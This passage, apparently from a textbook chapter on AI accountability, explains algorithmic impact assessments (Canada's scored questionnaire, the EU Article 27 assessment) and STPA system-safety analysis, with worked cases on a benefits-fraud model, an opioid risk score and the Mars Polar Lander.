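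The department first screens the system to decide whether it needs an assessment. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* list systems that always need an assessment and others that do not. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes a broader test, which covers systems that make or support a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The benefits model would qualify even though an officer makes the final decision.

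Next, the assessors set the scope by choosing which decisions, effects and alternatives to examine. Omissions can do the most damage at this stage. Assessors who examine only the flag will find nothing worse than an officer wasting an hour on a valid claim. They will find people who cannot pay their rent if they also examine the suspension, the letter that announces it and the months an appeal may take. The alternatives should include clearer application forms, which might prevent overpayments without a model.

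The assessors then list the people affected. These include claimants and the families who also live on the money. Officers may come under pressure to agree with the model. People whose symptoms come and go may have irregular records that resemble fraud. Some people who are entitled to the benefit may hear about the model and never apply. They would not appear in any dataset an auditor could examine, much like the missing over-55s in Barcelona.

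Consultation checks this list against the experience of the people on it. A claimant might point out, for instance, that the department sends its letters to an online account that many claimants cannot use. Consultation has to happen while the design can still be changed.

For each effect that remains, the assessors rate how likely and how severe it is, how long it would last, and whether anyone could reverse it. They then choose mitigations, such as a rule that payments continue until an officer has spoken to the claimant, and name the manager who must enforce the rule. If no mitigation reduces the risk enough, they should recommend abandoning the model.

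Finally, the department publishes the assessment and repeats it when the system or its use changes. The European Law Institute's rules also provide for an expert audit, a supervisory authority and a complaints procedure.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has turned most of these steps into an online form, which its departments must complete for any automated system that makes or supports decisions about the public. The form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated in May 2026), has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points.

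The Government of Canada revised the questions in 2025 and gives their wording in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The examples in this table are paraphrases.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Did you consider alternatives without automation? What would happen if you did not deploy the system? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it? Is there a non-automated fallback if it fails? |
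| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is it a trade secret? Have you checked whether any variables are proxies for protected traits? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, social assistance, immigration, employment or policing? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects be reversed? How would they affect rights, dignity, health and income? Which clients would suffer most? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? Do the training data represent the people it serves? |
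| Consultations (mitigation) | 4 | 10 | Did you consult the clients who will be most affected? |
| Other safeguards (mitigation) | 37 | 67 | Can clients challenge a decision? Do you log the cases in which staff override the system? |

The six risk areas add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the two mitigation areas to at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score is unchanged. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the project falls into: little or no impact (up to 25%), moderate (26% to 50%), high (51% to 75%) and very high (76% or more).

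The higher the level, the more the department must do. The following table comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments that the government made in June 2025. The adopted wording may differ in detail.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
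| Explanation | A general one online | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other traits | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Role of people | They check quality and can override the system | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
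| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Whatever the score, every department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and tell people how to challenge a decision. The experts who review a system may be officials, academics, researchers from advocacy groups or paid contractors. For systems at Level II or above, a guide from the Government of Canada (2025) recommends including people from affected groups in the consultations on this review where possible.

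Departments complete the form twice, when design begins and before the system goes into use. They publish the second version in English and French. After that they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level, even if the department has carried out the duties attached to that level.

### Scoring the benefits model

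Suppose that the department scores its benefits model as follows. The points are invented, but the maximums and thresholds are Canada's.

| Area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 13 | 22 |
| System | 7 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 31 | 52 |
| Data | 32 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **92** | **169** |
| Consultations | 6 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 52 | 67 |
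| **Mitigation score** | **58** | **77** |

The mitigation score is 75% of the maximum, so the department gets no deduction. The raw score of 92 is 54% of 169, which puts the model at Level III. An officer must make every final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system.

Now suppose the department earns four more mitigation points, perhaps by publishing how it tests its data for bias and by consulting another group. Its mitigation score rises to 62, or just over 80%. The raw score falls by 15% to 78.2, which is 46% of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II even though neither the model nor its effects on claimants have changed. Under the draft rules, the department would no longer need an officer to make the final decision, though it would have to complete a new assessment before removing the officer.

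The deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards, which is presumably its purpose. However, a department needs 62 mitigation points to get the full 15% and gets no deduction if it has 61.

The weights are also questionable. Data can contribute more points than impact can, so a project's level depends about as much on where its information comes from as on how it affects people. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and no other points, would have 60 points and reach only Level II. An even odder rule is that officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes a project look safer when officials know less about it.

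### A completed assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports an assessment that officials completed for a real system. The department, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, had a backlog of claims that might need recalculating. It received about 300,000 new cases a year, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the "no change" cases and concentrate on the others.

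The department used an earlier version of the form and scored 30 risk points, which put the model at Level I, the lowest. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. The questions about rights, equality, health, income and the environment contributed one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" every time.

The department gave thin reasons for its ratings. It pasted the same paragraph under rights and under equality and dignity, saying that the model will reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. This describes a benefit to the department without assessing the effect on anyone's rights. Under income, the department reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. It acknowledged that in the worst case the model would put someone who was owed more money into the "no change" group, but still rated the impact as little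 to none. It had consulted nobody outside government and had not analysed the data by gender or other traits.

As safeguards, staff would spot-check a random sample of the "no change" cases, and an officer would recalculate any claim if the person asked about it. But people ask only if they suspect a mistake, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood from 2023, required no public notice for a Level I system.

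The revised form would make this assessment somewhat harder to write, although a department could still paste in the same paragraph. Officials must now rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and explain the rating. They must also state whether they have compared the system's performance across groups. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes more detailed questions and more room to explain impacts as key changes in the 2025 revision.

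### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, though this duty does not apply yet. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Barcelona's employment agency would have to assess a high-risk hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

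The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the kinds of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they risk, using information the developer must supply. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if a harm occurs, including who is in charge internally and how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market. An organisation that has already done a data protection assessment can build on it.

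These requirements specify what the document must contain but not how to judge whether a risk is large. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for research projects that apply for EU funding. The note is not official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act. Applicants first plan the assessment, set its scope and identify the risks, then analyse the risks and decide how to manage them. Researchers answer one questionnaire and the ethics experts who review their answers use another, so researchers do not judge their own assessments.

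The method is to list rights and then identify how a system could interfere with each. Mantelero gives the example of a companion robot for schoolchildren. The values the robot suggests in conversation could affect the right to education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought and religion, and cultural diversity, and these effects would be hard to measure with a confusion matrix.

In 2021, Mantelero and Samantha Esposito published a method that includes a procedure for producing the ratings. It is one of several human-rights methods listed in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*. For each right, assessors derive likelihood from the probability of an adverse effect and the share of people exposed to it, and severity from the gravity of the effect and the effort needed to overcome it. They then use a table to convert these into a level of risk. After choosing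 mitigations, they rate the right again to see how much risk remains.

The assessors rate each right separately. If the benefits model put the right to social security at high risk, its harmless effect on freedom of expression would not lower the result. Canada's form adds the points from all areas into one total, so a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. The single number is more convenient because a department can see at once which duties apply, but a total is a poor guide to whether any one group is about to suffer serious harm.

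### When the impact is not the harm

Both methods depend on the assessors to decide what counts as an impact. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors construct impacts and do not simply discover them. An organisation can act on an effect only after someone has chosen it, defined it and found a way to measure or rate it. *Assembling Accountability*, by the same five researchers, gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact might be a difference between the error rates for men and women, and the harm is that someone unfairly does not get the job.

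The impact an assessment measures can differ from the harm people suffer. In the benefits model, assessors might define the economic impact of a wrongful suspension as the amount withheld until the department corrects its mistake. If the department always pays the money back, the net impact is zero, even for a claimant who lost a flat in the meantime. Once the assessment uses this measure, officials can reduce the impact without helping that claimant. For instance, they could shorten the average suspension by settling the easy cases quickly and making no more progress on the difficult ones.

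This criticism applies to fairness metrics too, since a metric is one way of constructing an impact. Metcalf and colleagues accept that people need to construct impacts, because an institution cannot respond to a harm it has no way of describing, but they are concerned about who constructs them. A company left to define its own impacts will tend to choose ones that it can measure cheaply and fix without changing its plans.

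They therefore tie impacts to accountability, which they treat as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a department or a company, must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the explanation, pass judgement and impose consequences. Which impacts matter depends partly on who the forum is. A court will ask about legal rights, a budget office about costs, and a tenants' association about evictions.

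Existing procedures vary widely by this standard. A data protection authority that can forbid a project is a forum in the full sense. Canada's Treasury Board is one too, but the draft rules require its approval only at Level IV, and the level depends on a score that the department gives itself. Under Article 27, an organisation must notify the authority of its results but need not wait for permission. When a company assesses its own product and keeps the assessment private, there is no forum, however good the assessment is.

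### An experiment with three forms

If assessors construct impacts, the wording of a form should affect what they notice, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) asked 38 university students with some knowledge of machine learning to fill in assessment forms during an 80-minute online class. They randomly divided the students into teams of three or four, in which each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative.

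All the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that looked and sounded like a real person. Half assessed it as a general-purpose product, and half as a tool for conducting first-round job interviews. Each team used a form from Canada, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft. The first two forms consisted mostly of closed questions, while Microsoft's mostly required written answers. The students each answered a questionnaire on their own before and after the exercise.

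Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product, choosing from a list that included fairness, safety and human autonomy. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also assigned more responsibility to machine-learning experts, with the average rising from 4.24 to 4.50. That increase was largest among those who used Canada's form, which had the most detailed section on mitigation.

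Some of the students' new concerns matched questions on the form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, and nobody else, named stereotyping among their top concerns, and several who had used the US form mentioned children. Some students also raised problems that no one had listed beforehand, such as job losses, and more of them proposed specific remedies.

So a form can get people to think about harms they would otherwise have missed, but they may still miss harms it doesn't mention. The numbers are weak evidence because the sample was small, Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and no comparison group discussed the product without a form. The students might have become worried after talking about a lifelike chatbot for an hour anyway. The study also couldn't show whether a worried team goes on to build a safer product.

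The students complained that open questions relied on the respondent's imagination and that yes-or-no questions hid nuance. Many lacked information about the product, which existed only as a one-paragraph description, and some did not understand the legal terms. Those assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled because it could be used in almost any industry.

Users of Canada's form could not tell how their answers turned into points. One wanted to go back and see which other choices would have lowered the score, a feature that would be as useful for getting a flattering result as for designing a safer system. Another noticed that many of the mitigation questions concerned only whether a procedure existed, so a department could earn the points with an in-house procedure of any quality.

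### How defenders reply

Some of these faults are specific to particular forms, whose owners can fix them. One student objected that nothing in Canada's form had made the team think about accessibility or which groups the model might harm most. The current form has questions on both. Officials must now also summarise many of the procedures they claim credit for. The government has reviewed the underlying directive four times since launching it in 2019, and the team responsible for the form calls it a work in progress, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

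A harder objection is that ratings are less repeatable than metrics. One team may call a suspended benefit a moderate impact and another a very high one. Defenders can answer that publishing the reasons for a rating lets others check it, though less fully than they can check a metric by repeating the measurement. The unemployment insurance assessment was poor, but the department had to publish its reasons, so anyone can see that a paragraph about workload does not justify a rating on dignity. If the department had reported only that its model was 90% accurate, readers would have had less to object to. Publication helps only if someone reads the document and the department has to respond.

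Assessors can use both ratings and measurements. On Canada's form, officials must state whether they have compared the system's performance across groups and which bias metrics they used. If they found a difference, they must also state whether it is justified and whether they have dealt with its consequences. Without a metric, officials might not know about the difference, but a metric cannot answer either of those questions.

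Older assessments have a discouraging record. The Scottish Government's research review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found that officials often start late and do the minimum. Dutch officials, for example, tend to fill in a form for assessing new regulations when there is little room left to consider alternatives. Canada's rule that departments assess a system at the start of design and again before launch is a sensible response. The first assessment can still influence the plan, and the second can draw on the details that Johnson and Heidari's students lacked. However, departments may not obey the rule, and critics complain that even a conscientious assessment gives engineers too little detail to work with.

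Defenders of impact assessment mostly agree that it needs a forum, as Metcalf and colleagues argue, who say they want impact assessment to succeed too. They advise keeping the impacts in an assessment as close as possible to the harms people report, and letting a wide range of people help design the process as well as comment on the result. For the benefits model, that would mean asking claimants how a suspension had harmed them before deciding how to measure the harm.

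## The case for analysing the whole system as engineers analyse safety

Someone assessing the benefits model might conclude that a wrongful suspension could make a claimant lose their home, without knowing which decision has to change to prevent it. Engineers who work on aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants have studied this kind of problem for decades. They have learned that a system can cause a disaster while every part works as intended, so making each part more reliable does not necessarily make the whole safe. Supporters of system safety argue that a system that uses AI can likewise cause harm even if its model passes every test of accuracy and fairness.

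### A crash with no broken part

In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which used rocket engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors would briefly give a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded in mid-air, but nobody included this in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggest in the *STPA Handbook* that this was because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to spread out the computer's workload. The engines shut off about 40 metres above the surface, and the fall destroyed the lander.

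*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) calls this explanation a best guess. If it is right, no component failed. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that the legs unfolded as planned, the vibration was within the design limits, and the computer shut off the engines as specified. A more reliable computer would also have shut them off.

Extra safety equipment can cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

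The sociologist Charles Perrow used cases like this to argue that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and that society should not build the most dangerous ones. Dulac and colleagues agree with much of Perrow's diagnosis but reject this conclusion. They argue that Perrow considered only one way to improve safety, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or make its parts less dependent on one another. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

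A person who checks an AI system's output is also a kind of backup. That person may add little protection if they assume the software is usually right, as the wrongful arrests after face recognition matches suggest.

### Why a list of failures is not enough

Engineers traditionally look for dangers with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) traces to a US military procedure of 1949. Analysts list a system's components, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. They often also estimate the probability of each failure and combine these estimates into a figure for the whole system's reliability.

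For the Mars lander, analysts might list a dead sensor, an engine that does not ignite and a computer that loses power. An alert analyst could add a false touchdown signal, but nothing in the method would lead them to do so, because engineers expected the signal and did not regard it as a failure.

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics engineer at MIT, set out an alternative account of accidents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In the handbook, she explains that studying components separately works only if they behave the same alone as they do together and there are no feedback loops between them. These conditions hold well enough for many electromechanical machines, but much less so for systems with a lot of software and human decisions.

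Probability estimates can also mislead. The handbook gives the example of a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one type of malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

STPA, the method that Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas developed from this account, differs from FMEA at almost every step.

| | FMEA | STPA |
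|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of components | A list of losses |
| What analysts look for | Ways in which each component could fail | Unsafe decisions and interactions, whether or not anything fails |
| Treatment of likelihood | Analysts often estimate how probable each failure is | Analysts assume the worst case |
| Result | Failures to make rarer or less serious | Rules that people and machines must follow to prevent the losses |

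The handbook says that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found and many more, at a lower cost. This strong claim comes from the method's developers and concerns traditional engineering, not social harm.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) tried both methods on text-to-image AI models. Both methods revealed social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to find them. The paper does not report a full analysis by either method, so it cannot show which is better. It suggests that even a search for failures can be useful if the analysts count bad decisions by developers as failures.

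Critics of current AI audits argue that fairness metrics have the same weakness as FMEA, because auditors usually apply them to a model on its own. The weakness depends on what the auditor measures, and the Barcelona audit covered a whole hiring process. But even its stage-by-stage comparisons could not show which decision had produced a difference, or what would happen if someone changed that decision.

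### Safety as control

In Leveson's account, losses happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. STPA therefore represents a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about the results. The controller also needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process. The lander's computer controlled the engines and received feedback from the leg sensors, but its process model wrongly recorded the spacecraft as being on the ground.

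Thomas lists four things that any controller needs: a suitable goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. A loan officer who approves or rejects applicants based on a score, but never learns what happens to those rejected, lacks a way to observe the process.

An example in the handbook shows how this changes the search for a remedy. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to correct the simulator's software rather than buy stronger pedals, retrain the pilots or punish them.

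### Losses and hazards in a drug risk score

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022), in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, applied STPA to a score that American doctors and pharmacists use when prescribing or dispensing opioids and certain other drugs. The score is supposed to show how likely a patient is to misuse them. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account.

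The scores are part of state programmes that monitor prescriptions. Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of the 51 programmes (including the District of Columbia's) used a machine-learning score. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use one. Many of these organisations bought the same product, so a flaw in it could affect patients across much of the country.

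STPA's first step is to list the losses. The team listed about 30, drawing on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of harms, and then grouped them into five categories.

| Category of loss | Examples |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or disability | A patient dies or lives with untreated pain |
| Unequal benefits and harms | Patients from one group get higher scores and worse treatment |
| Social and economic injury | A patient loses a job, their privacy or their reputation |
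| Damage to health care | A doctor drops a patient or can no longer exercise clinical judgement |
| Coerced crime or unsafe treatment | A patient in pain buys drugs illegally |

People disagree about whether a damaged reputation can be a loss in the same sense as a death, but STPA's definition allows for both.

The analysts then identify hazards, the states of the system that can lead to these losses. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence. For example, the operators of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, but they can control the release of the material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths it may cause are the loss.

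The team found 11 hazards for the drug score. A doctor might prescribe too much or too little, for instance, or a patient's score might be too high, too low or leaked to outsiders. Other hazards included biased data and too many false positives and false negatives. Three concerned care more directly: a doctor abandons a patient, a patient does not get the most effective treatment, or a patient gives up on the medical system.

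This list does not entirely follow the handbook, which advises analysts to describe the state of the whole system and leave faults in individual components for later. The list includes biased data, which is a component fault. The team also listed abandonment as both a loss and a hazard. The distinction between losses and hazards seems harder to draw for a clinic than for a nuclear plant.

### Finding unsafe control actions

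The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of all the control loops. Doctors, pharmacists, software and developers can appear in it as controllers. People outside the organisation can help to draw it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which uses public registers of government algorithms, describes a study in which researchers asked participants to focus on this step because the full method was so complex. The researchers then used the participants' maps in a complete STPA.

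Jatho and colleagues identified seven main control loops around the drug score and analysed the two they considered most important, one for patient care and one for the developers' decisions about the problem and the data.

In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. An action might do so if the controller withholds it, gives it, mistimes it, or applies it too much or too little. In the patient-care loop, the control action was the score itself, and the team found four ways it could be unsafe.

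| Control action | Hazards that may follow |
|---|---|
| No score, so the value defaults to zero | A doctor overprescribes to a patient who is susceptible to addiction |
| A score | A doctor abandons the patient, the patient does not get the best treatment, or the patient gives up on the medical system |
| A score that is too low | A doctor overprescribes, or the system misses too many people at risk |
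| A score that is too high | A doctor prescribes too little, the system wrongly flags too many people, or any of the three hazards listed for giving a score occurs |

The entry for simply giving a score is an especially good example of why system safety is useful. The team listed scores that are too high or too low separately, which implies that even a correct score can be dangerous. Making the model more accurate, or equalising its errors between groups, would not remove this danger.

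The team treated timing as irrelevant, which is questionable. A score based on old records might count against a patient who has since recovered.

The other nine unsafe control actions were in the developers' loop. The developers' choices of data, features and objective function (the quantity that training is meant to optimise) could each lead to every hazard except a leaked score. Analysts can therefore use STPA to trace a patient's untreated pain back to a decision the developers made before the model existed.

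### From a loss to a design requirement

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why others might fail to carry out a safe one. Beginners may find this difficult. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for practitioners who get stuck.

The drug study does not state design requirements for the score, but the handbook's simple rule for writing them is to turn each unsafe control action into its opposite. The following chain applies this rule to one of the team's findings.

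| Stage | Drug score |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | A doctor abandons a patient who still needs treatment |
| Unsafe control action | The system gives the doctor a high score for a patient in treatment when keeping that patient would harm the doctor's own rating |
| Loss scenario | The doctor drops the patient to protect the rating, and the patient buys opioids illegally and overdoses |
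| Design requirement | The system must not give a doctor a score in circumstances where continuing necessary treatment would harm the doctor's rating |

The words about the doctor's rating specify when the action is unsafe. The handbook requires analysts to state this because designers would not include an action that was always unsafe. Jatho and colleagues' table mostly omits these circumstances, which makes it harder to turn an entry into a requirement. In this case, the circumstances come from their discussion of the results.

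The requirement also leaves designers free to choose a solution. They could stop rating doctors by their patients' scores, or correct the ratings for doctors who treat many high-risk patients. Withholding the score would also satisfy the requirement, but would bring back the risk of overprescribing to someone susceptible to addiction.

Because any requirement may fail, the handbook also recommends planning what to do if the hazard occurs. If a doctor does stop treating a patient, someone must find out and arrange other care.

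Each safeguard becomes a new part of the control structure, so the analysts have to repeat the process. For example, the state might give a nurse the job of finding the patient a new doctor. The analysts would then have to consider what happens if every doctor nearby has the same reason to refuse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* includes this repetition in its version of STPA for software that uses machine learning.

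### What the analysis found

Jatho and colleagues concluded that the drug score targeted the wrong outcome. The official goals were to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses. According to the team, the developers had instead optimised the score to reduce a proxy, drug diversion, which includes illegal distribution and use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. A patient who loses a prescription and turns to street drugs may improve the diversion figures while facing a greater risk of overdose.

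The team pointed out that diversion and opioid prescribing had fallen as states adopted monitoring programmes, while overdose deaths had risen. These figures, from early 2022, are weak evidence that the programmes caused any deaths. Illicit fentanyl spread over the same period and could explain much of the increase. It is also uncertain what the score optimised, because the team could not inspect it and state manuals described important variables as predictive of accidental overdose deaths.

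In their second finding, Jatho and colleagues argue that a doctor whose patients have high scores in total may come under pressure that has nothing to do with any one patient's needs. Doctors may then avoid people who need opioids, and pharmacists may turn them away. Both might believe they were being cautious. An auditor who examined only the model would not see this pressure, because it comes from how institutions use the scores.

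The team also considered how often such a score would be wrong, relying on the economist Angela Kilby, who had built models from data and features similar to those behind the real scores. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores in her models, only 11% were true positives, and this group included just 37% of all the patients the score was supposed to find.

In a population of 100,000, the system would flag 1,000 people. About 110 would need help and 890 would not, and the system would miss about 187 others who did. Jatho and colleagues describe both the false positive rate and the false negative rate as high. By the usual definition, however, the false positive rate is only about 0.9%, because the system passes over almost 99,000 people who do not need help. The share of flags that are wrong is high, at 89%. An auditor who reported only the false positive rate could make this system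 look harmless.

The harm from the 890 wrong flags depends on what happens next. Most of those patients may lose little if a flag leads to a careful conversation with a doctor, but many will go without treatment if a pharmacist can refuse a prescription because of the score alone. STPA directs attention to that difference, but the error rates came from an ordinary test of a model.

### Limits of the drug study

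Jatho and colleagues studied a notional system that they reconstructed from public material, such as user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and published research. The vendor may have had safeguards that do not appear in these sources. The team also did not analyse five of the seven main control loops.

The team consisted of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. It included no practising doctors or pharmacists, and no patients who had lost access to treatment. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that STPA depends more than conventional safety analysis on what the team knows. A patient might have described consequences that no one on the team had thought of.

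The study had no comparison group either. Jatho and colleagues report that STPA led them to the mismatch between diversion and overdose almost immediately, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. But the team already had access to the earlier research. A fairer test would have several teams unfamiliar with the problem work from the same documents, some using STPA and others an impact assessment. Without such a test, nobody can separate the method's contribution from that of the people using it.

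The same paper's second case, on police face recognition, had similar limits. Together the two cases show that analysts can apply STPA to a social system and obtain specific results, but not that this led anyone to build a safer system.

### Adapting STPA to AI

According to Thomas, proper training in STPA takes about 40 hours of practice. For people without this training, Rismani and colleagues wrote a guideline called the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which they based on their three case studies.

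| System | Who or what makes the decision | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| A warning system for sepsis in preterm infants | A clinician decides on tests and treatment | An infant's life or health, time, a doctor's reputation, patient privacy |
| A system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes | Software decides on the dose without human involvement | A patient's life or health, comfort and autonomy, efficiency, money |
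| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | An artist writes the prompts | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |

Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps but adapted each to AI. In the first, analysts look for possible losses in taxonomies of harm, regulations and research with affected communities, because the traditional lists of deaths and damaged property are too short. They also decide which part of the system to examine. In each case study, Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries, around activities such as preparing data, developing the model and using the product. Developers can control a model's data and design, but not exactly what it learns, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model would leave out many decisions that people can change.

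In the second step, analysts establish who really controls whom. A sepsis warning is feedback to clinicians if they are free to ignore it, but the system is controlling them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, but a false alarm is much harder to stop when clinicians must act on it.

For the third step, Rismani and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unsafe control action. A device may malfunction, as when an insulin pump releases too little insulin. People may make a poor design decision or misuse the system. People may also fail to communicate, as when model developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet the requirements before launch.

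A poor design decision could defeat the purpose of the sepsis system, which is to warn clinicians before they suspect an infection. Developers might accidentally train it on variables that already reflect a clinician's suspicion. The model could then do well in tests on old records but give no useful warning in a real ward, because the evidence it relies on would appear only after someone had noticed the problem.

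The fourth step needed the fewest changes. The loss scenarios covered technical faults, users who misunderstood a system and gaps between teams. One common gap arose when developers used a dataset that another group had collected and had no established way to report problems to its creators.

### Four claimed benefits

The first benefit Rismani and colleagues claim is that analysts can examine the whole system and spot dangers that build up from minor problems. For example, a slightly unreliable sepsis warning and a slightly confusing display might each seem acceptable to the team responsible, but together they could lead a clinician to order the wrong test.

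Analysts can also account for social factors. They have to agree on the losses at the start, so they can list a loss of autonomy or privacy before anyone chooses a technical measure. They can then connect that loss to a deadline, a company policy or a user's misunderstanding as easily as to a fault in the code. However, STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues admit is a poor way to describe people who make decisions together or influence one another informally.

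Another claimed benefit is clear accountability, because the analysis links each harm to the people who can prevent it. In the image-generator study, the diagram showed that data scientists did not report back to the analyst who set the safety requirements for the data. In response, the company could require the analyst to approve each dataset before anyone used it. A diagram can show who could prevent a harm, but managers still have to give those people the time and authority to do so.

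Finally, analysts can update the diagram as the system changes, which matters for AI that keeps learning. If the insulin software starts to recommend different doses as it adapts to a patient, the analysts can record this as a change in its control actions and check for new hazards. But the diagram does not detect the change, so someone has to monitor the doses and know when to reopen the analysis.

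The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from Rismani and colleagues' own reflections on using the method. The lead author carried out the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them. For outside information, the sepsis study relied mainly on one published paper and a preliminary meeting with the project's developers, while the image-generator study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, and their comments helped make its language clearer. Nobody tested whether newcomers using PHASE found more hazards than they would have with another method.

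Such a test would be worthwhile, because a full analysis takes time that companies may not want to spend. Interviews with 30 practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) suggested that safety methods could bring useful structure to their work but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Rismani and colleagues warn that a company could use a hasty analysis to justify an unsafe design. They call for agreed standards on what a good analysis must contain, so that outsiders can tell a thorough one from one done for show.

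## Do measurements of a model track the harm people suffer?

ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white defendants. Some people treat that gap as evidence of harm, because a high rating can lead to jail and so more Black defendants are probably jailed unnecessarily. Others reply that the gap only describes the scores. Judges decide who goes to jail, and a judge may follow the score, ignore it, or follow it only for some defendants.

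A gap in errors between groups amounts to a gap in harm only under several assumptions. The outcome in the records has to be the one that matters. Staff have to act on the output, and in much the same way for every group. A mistake has to harm people in one group about as much as people in another, and correct outputs must not hurt anyone. These assumptions may roughly hold for a filter that automatically discards applications from qualified people. They do not all hold for the opioid risk score, since even a correct score could lead a doctor to drop a patient.

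### Spending as a stand-in for sickness

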